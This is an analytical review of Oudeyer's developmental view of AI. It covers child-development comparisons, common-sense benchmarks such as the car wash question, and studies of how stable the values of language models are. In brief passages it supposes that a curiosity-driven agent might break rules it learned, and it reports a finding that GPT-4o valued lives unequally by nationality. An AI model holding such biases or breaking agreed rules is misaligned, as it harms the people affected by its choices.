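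Kovač and colleagues, drawing on Tomasello, report that children from about the age of three object when others break the rules of a game, and that a little later they begin to hold themselves to such standards. Children also seem to want to belong. Four-year-olds who watched an adult pour rice copied even a useless step, perhaps to fit in, though psychologists dispute the reason. An agent driven by learning progress has no such motive. It might learn most about a rule by breaking it, and would have no reason to stop breaking it once it had learned.

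Culture can still influence an agent's goals as well as its knowledge. IMAGINE makes its goals from the descriptions it has received, so it tends to pursue the kinds of things its teachers thought worth describing. This influence falls well short of getting an agent to keep a promise that it would benefit from breaking.

Colas and colleagues recognised part of the problem when they wrote that exposure to culture alone might not be enough, and that engineers might have to build in a disposition to share goals with others. Kovač and colleagues left morality and fairness for later work. The 2022 proposal therefore gives a plausible account of how a machine could learn what people value, but it offers no mechanism that would make the machine care about those values.

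### Three uses of child development

In the June 2026 essay, Oudeyer writes that using "intelligence measures developed for humans makes little sense" for AI, and compares it to giving ants a language test. Yet in the same essay he faults AI for errors a six-year-old would not make, and calls it "very far from the intelligence of a cat or a bird". Whether these statements conflict depends on how he uses the comparison.

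Developmental psychology can supply mechanisms, such as learning progress or scaffolding. An engineer can test whether a machine learns better with one of them without asking whether the machine is as clever as a child. Oudeyer's niche argument supports this use, since a machine that must cope with a changing human culture may benefit from the ways children cope with it.

Child development can also supply tasks, arranged in the order in which children master them. The niche argument allows this too, provided that the machine is meant to work among people. A household robot, for example, needs to be able to follow a pointing finger. But models may not master the tasks in the same order. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 picture puzzles that call for skills children acquire early, such as following a line through a tangle. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored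 49.7%, against 94.1% for adults, and in a pilot it came about 20% behind six-year-olds. The same model had scored 92.8% on a test of university-level questions about images. So difficulty with these puzzles doesn't imply that a model is far from handling university-level questions, the way it would for a child.

The niche argument rules out a third use of child development, as a scale that gives a machine an overall mental age or ranks it below a cat. The puzzle results show why such a scale would be misleading. Gemini did much better than GPT-5.2 overall, but it solved only 13.2% of the puzzles about connecting lines, while GPT-5.2 solved 31.6%. Some published age comparisons also rest on very little data. In *KidVis* (2026), another visual test, the children's score of about 95 out of 100 comes from three children.

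Oudeyer's remark about the six-year-old is defensible as a warning about reliability. People naturally assume that anyone who can pass a university mathematics exam can also give sensible everyday advice, and with AI that assumption may be wrong. His remark about cats and birds is harder to defend. He explains that animals adapt quickly to a changing environment and use very little energy. Those are fair points of comparison, but they don't establish a ranking of intelligence.

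### The car wash in 2026

The warning about reliability also depends on whether the errors still happen. Oudeyer's example, whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, spread on social media in February 2026. Soon afterwards, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question ten times each for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, and reported the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave the right answer every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Another 33 models, including GPT-5.2, never got it right.

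So when Oudeyer wrote in June that "you can get an absurd answer", he was right about many systems but not about the best ones. The comparison with children is less well supported, because none of these studies put the question to six-year-olds. Of 10,000 people who did answer it, only 71.5% chose to drive, though they were given just two buttons and no context, and some may have answered carelessly.

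A model may also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance to the car wash for seven models. Six preferred walking when the car wash was close and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the car has to be there at any distance. The seventh recommended driving at every distance because it had a general bias towards driving, but its preference varied with distance in the same way.

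Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of questions in which one small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reversed the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.6 always detected an obstacle when there was one, but it also answered as if there were one in 18% of the cases without any, compared with 10% for human raters. DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two cases apart about as well as the raters did, although the researchers had kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

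Newer models still fall for harder versions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues hid impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of 1,145 questions, while GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%. The researchers had selected questions that fooled a model, so these figures do not measure how often models go wrong in ordinary use. None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

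The causes of the error matter more to Oudeyer's argument than its frequency, because he attributes such errors to models' lack of a body and of interaction with the world. But Wu and colleagues found that models could often state the relevant fact when asked about it outside the misleading task. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, led to the same conclusion, that models know a car wash needs a car but fail to use that knowledge. Changing the prompt can be enough to make them use it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% by making it set out the situation and the task before answering. But in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with such instructions alone, and at most 30% of the time when they were part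 of a long prompt from a commercial product.

These findings weaken the case that the model needed a body to get the answer right. They fit better with the explanation that it lacked functional grounding.

### How fast AI adapts

New evidence also bears on Oudeyer's claim that animals adapt faster than AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The model used a setup that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency.

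The result shows that an AI system can adapt to some unfamiliar environments in fewer steps than people need, but it does not settle Oudeyer's comparison, because a cat cannot take the test. The test counts actions rather than electricity use, so it does not address his point about energy. It also does not show how well such a system would cope in the physical world, as a cat must.

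## Stable values and identity in language models

A person who values tradition more than excitement at twenty will probably still do so some years later, and an evening of chess won't change that. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, including Oudeyer, argued that language models lack this stability. They thought it was a mistake for researchers to treat a model's personality test results as facts about an individual.

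Oudeyer and his colleagues proposed describing a language model as a superposition of perspectives, meaning that it holds many viewpoints and each context brings out one of them. They borrowed the term from quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in several states at once until a measurement leaves it in one. In their analogy, the prompt is the measurement. On this view, nobody can question a model from a neutral standpoint, because even the choice of language brings out some perspective. They attribute this to training, in which a model learns from texts by people with very different values and then from the ratings of many people who also differ. If an LLM is a culture model, as Oudeyer says, it has also absorbed the disagreements within a culture.

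Murray Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested that a model plays characters, choosing one to suit the conversation. Kovač and colleagues consider their own idea similar but broader. In their sense, an automatically generated log file has a perspective, and so does code written by thousands of people, though neither has a character behind it.

### What moved GPT-3.5's values

The researchers gave the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 questionnaires that psychologists had developed for people. In one, the respondent reads descriptions of people and rates how much each is "like you" on a six-point scale. It covers ten personal values, including benevolence (care for those close to you), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tradition, achievement and power. Another covers six cultural values, such as individualism.

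The researchers placed material unrelated to values before or around each question. They asked every question separately, so the model never saw its earlier answers. They repeated each questionnaire with 50 random orders of the options, because models are sensitive to that order.

| What varied | Versions | Personal values that shifted | Cultural values that shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat before the question | Chess, history, a poem, grammar, a joke | All 10 | All 6 |
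| The format of the question | Chat, configuration file, Python, C++, LaTeX | All 10 | All 6 |
| A Wikipedia paragraph before the question | Six genres of music | All but power | All but power distance and masculinity |

When the question appeared as C++ code instead of chat, the model scored lower on benevolence, universalism and self-direction, and higher on power. It scored higher on indulgence after a chat about jokes than after one about grammar.

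These shifts were statistically significant, but with 50 repetitions even a small shift can be. The appendix therefore gives effect sizes, using Cohen's d:

d = (average in one context − average in another) ÷ standard deviation.

The largest change was 5.86, for power in chat and in C++. In the human studies that the researchers used for comparison, the largest change was 0.53. Conformity changed by that amount between the ages of 20 and 28, and benevolence changed by the same amount when students read a text meant to promote it.

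The contrast looks larger than it is because the standard deviation in a human study reflects how much people differ from one another, while here it reflects how much one model's scores vary when the answer options are reordered. To use invented numbers, a 0.6-point change in score gives a d of 0.6 if people typically differ by 1 point, but a d of 6 if reordering the options typically moves the score by 0.1. Kovač and colleagues admit that the analogy between people and answer orders is imperfect.

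Their other comparison is fairer. It measures how well the ten values kept their order of importance, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. Between chat and C++ the correlation was 0.05, so the two orders were almost unrelated. Between the grammar and joke conversations it was 0.40. Young adults followed from age 20 to 28 averaged 0.59, and soldiers before and after six months in Afghanistan averaged 0.75. But the correlation was 0.87 between the chess and poem conversations, and at least 0.77 between any two music paragraphs. The music detectably changed nearly every value but left their order mostly the same.

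The C++ result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. A model that fills in a line of code may not be expressing values, in which case the questionnaire no longer measures them. That would still count against treating the model as an individual, since a person who reads a question in an odd layout remains the same person. The result is weaker evidence about whether an assistant's values change when someone chats with it.

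Sensitivity to context can also be useful for steering a model toward chosen values. The researchers told 16 models to give great weight to particular values and measured how far those values scored above the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 reached a gap of 0.68 for personal values, but no model exceeded 0.28 for cultural values.

### Keeping a role through a conversation

Someone who uses a model to simulate people wants the values it expresses to depend only on the person being simulated. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, again including Oudeyer, tested 21 models for this kind of stability in *Stick to your Role!* (2024). Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books, or 50 well-known people such as Marilyn Monroe and Joseph Stalin. It discussed one of the five topics from the earlier study with a copy of itself, which acted as the user, and then answered the questionnaire in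 its role.

The researchers borrowed two measures from psychology. One of them, rank-order stability, measures whether the simulated characters keep the same order on a value across contexts. If Gandalf is more benevolent than Sauron after a chat about chess, he should still be more benevolent after a joke. The researchers ranked all the characters on one value in each context, correlated the rankings, and averaged the correlations over the ten values and every pair of contexts.

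Ipsative stability concerns a single profile and shows whether its values keep their order. A rank correlation measures this:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of values. Take a profile of four values, and suppose that the top two change places. Two values move by one rank each, so the squared changes add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The same swap among ten values costs much less and gives 0.99. To bring ten values down to about 0.85, three pairs of values that stand two places apart would have to change places.

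Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral, did best on both measures.

| Measure | Best model | People from age 10 to 12 | People from age 20 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order, fictional characters | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Rank-order, real people | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Ipsative, no role | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Kovač and colleagues use this comparison only to show where models are less stable than people. The people had two or eight years in which to change, and some were children whose values were still forming. For the models, only the topic of a short chat changed, and they were playing figures whose characters are well known. Both differences make it easier for the models to look stable, so a score below the human figure, like the 0.43, means that a model's values are less stable than people's. A score above it, like the 0.84, doesn't show that they are as stable, because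 the human studies didn't measure how much people's values move after a chat about chess.

Longer conversations made the role-play worse. As the chats grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while its ipsative stability hardly changed. This could happen if the characters drifted towards the same profile, because each character's values would keep a consistent order while the differences between characters shrank. To check, the researchers gave Mixtral the questionnaire with no role and no conversation, and found that the characters moved closer to that neutral profile as the chats grew longer.

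If a model were only a superposition of perspectives, it would be odd for Gandalf and Sauron to drift close to the profile the model shows without an assigned role. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training models to act as assistants has biased them towards this profile. Such training does seem to make the default profile more stable. Without an assigned role, every model trained this way had higher ipsative stability than its counterpart without the training.

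The evidence of instability is therefore much clearer for role-play than for the assistant itself. All 21 models scored below the human figures when they played roles. Without a role, the best models kept their values in largely the same order from topic to topic. Others did not, including Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, which scored 0.47.

A questionnaire may also reveal little about what a model will do. The researchers let the Tolkien characters choose how many of their ten coins to give a beggar, and what to do with a stranger's lost bag of gold. The best rank-order stability was 0.31 for the beggar and 0.16 for the gold. In the more stable models, characters who scored high on benevolence tended to give more, but even in Mixtral the correlation stayed below 0.3.

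### Newer models and a dispute over method

Role-play has improved a great deal since then. On the Flowers team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which includes models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the highest rank-order stability, 0.81. Llama 3.3 70B is within 0.01 of that. Mixtral, the best model in the 2024 study on fictional characters, scores 0.28. The leaderboard's test differs from the 2024 one in using a new cast of 50 personas, a different topic for each persona, and much longer contexts. Its 0.81 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.43 in the 2024 study. But all the models on the leaderboard took the same test, so the gap between 0.28 and 0.81 is a real advance.

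Stability seems to increase with model size. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, it rises from 0.02 with 1 billion parameters to 0.31 with 3 billion, 0.55 with 8 billion and 0.76 with 70 billion. The low scores of 2024 thus reflected the models of that time more than a permanent trait of LLMs. The leaderboard lists no Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

It also reports whether the questionnaire works on models as it is meant to on people. For instance, answers to questions about the same value should correlate, and psychologists usually want a standard index of fit to exceed 0.90. The highest score on the leaderboard is 0.845. Models have become better at staying in role, but it remains uncertain whether their answers measure the same ten values as people's answers do.

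Researchers disagree more sharply about models that haven't been given a role. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded that LLMs have value systems, which become more coherent as models grow more capable. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Preferences are incoherent if they form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed such a cycle.

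The researchers then gave each outcome a score, called a utility, so that a bigger gap between two scores meant a more reliable preference. These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

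Mazeika and colleagues ran one check that comes close to Oudeyer's question. They put the choices after long, unrelated records of software work, and the rankings given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed. Translating the questions or relabelling the options also made little difference. This need not contradict the 2023 C++ result, because in that test the question itself was written as code, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked it in ordinary words after the code. They also tested newer models.

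Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less consistency. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sometimes they reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries. In another experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating strongly changed the models' apparent preference between long-term and short-term thinking.

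Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. They concluded that the preference came largely from how the question was asked.

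This is good evidence against GPT-4o having a settled view about whose life is worth more, but weaker evidence that its values are unstable. A person who values all lives equally would also have to name somebody if the question allowed no other answer, and would not be changing their mind. A consistent tie-break could still matter in a system that has to choose, for example when it ranks requests for help.

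Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the two groups treat noise. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question with the options in both orders and combine the answers, which removes some of the inconsistency that Khan and colleagues measure. GPT-4o can have steady preferences on average even if individual answers depend on how the prompt is laid out. The average is useful for describing a model's general tendencies, but a user who asks once gets a single answer that may differ from it.

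Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* that a model's steadiness also varies with the subject. They gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 tasks on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ, in both English and Chinese. Changing the language of the prompt did not reliably switch the models from one cultural pattern to the other. English prompts sometimes drew more attention to the background of a scene than Chinese ones, the reverse of the human pattern. In tasks about emotion, however, the variation disappeared and the models responded as a relentlessly positive "helpful assistant", which the researchers attribute to training on human ratings.

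Together, the later studies support a narrower claim than the one Kovač and colleagues made in 2023. Many of a model's expressed values depend on context in ways that a person's do not. But training can also produce a default assistant that recurs across conversations and is more like an individual than the superposition view allows. GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the dispute, dates from 2024, so these studies can't show how stable the defaults of late 2026 models are.

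### Who chooses the values

Developers use alignment to strengthen some of a model's tendencies and weaken others. In his 2025 essay, Oudeyer described alignment as fitting a model's behaviour to the values and cultural preferences of its users. He regards this as a political problem more than a technical one, because somebody has to decide which cultural patterns a model should keep and which biases it should lose.

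Oudeyer gives the example of an image generator that drew the Nazi army with women and soldiers of various skin colours. Its developers had trained it to avoid stereotypes, and it did so even when depicting a historical fact. Better engineering might teach a system to recognise a question about history, but it would not settle which version of a disputed history the system should tell. In his June 2026 essay, Oudeyer wrote that American, Chinese and French systems will give different accounts of Tiananmen.

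He compares choosing training texts and ratings to educating children. Most states have long-established methods for deciding what schools teach. He sees no such organised approach in AI, where companies make most of these decisions internally and publish too little about them. As a first step, he wants trusted outside institutions to be able to examine the training data. He also warns that the alignment techniques a democracy could use to pass on its values could also be used by a state or company that wants to control what people think.

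This argument assumes that a model has a worldview to pass on, which seems to conflict with the idea that its values change with the context. Both can be true if developers influence which perspectives come up most often. A model that gives one account of Tiananmen in nearly every conversation will spread that account, even if a clever prompt can draw out another. But the developer's nationality may not reliably predict the rest of the model's outlook. Hu and colleagues found that a model's country of origin did not predict whether its answers followed East Asian or American patterns, although their tasks tested perception and emotion, not politics.

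It is also unclear how firm a model's values should be. Kovač and colleagues noted in 2023 that some applications need a model that can take on many outlooks, while others need one that nobody can talk out of its principles. They cited Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written set of principles, as an attempt to build the second kind. The right degree of firmness differs between a tutor that plays historical figures and an assistant that handles medical questions, and Oudeyer thinks the public should have a say in these choices.

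In June 2026 Oudeyer also called the notion of superintelligence "questionable" because it implies a contest between AI and humans over who is stronger. He would rather ask what people can do with AI that they could not do before. In his earlier essay, he worried that talk of "super-intelligence" in the media encourages students to overrate both the software and themselves.

The objection follows from his view that intelligence has no single scale. Neither it nor his case against "general" intelligence settles whether machines could outperform people at most kinds of work. He does not discuss catastrophic risk in the June essay, and his doubts about the word do not commit him to a view on that risk.
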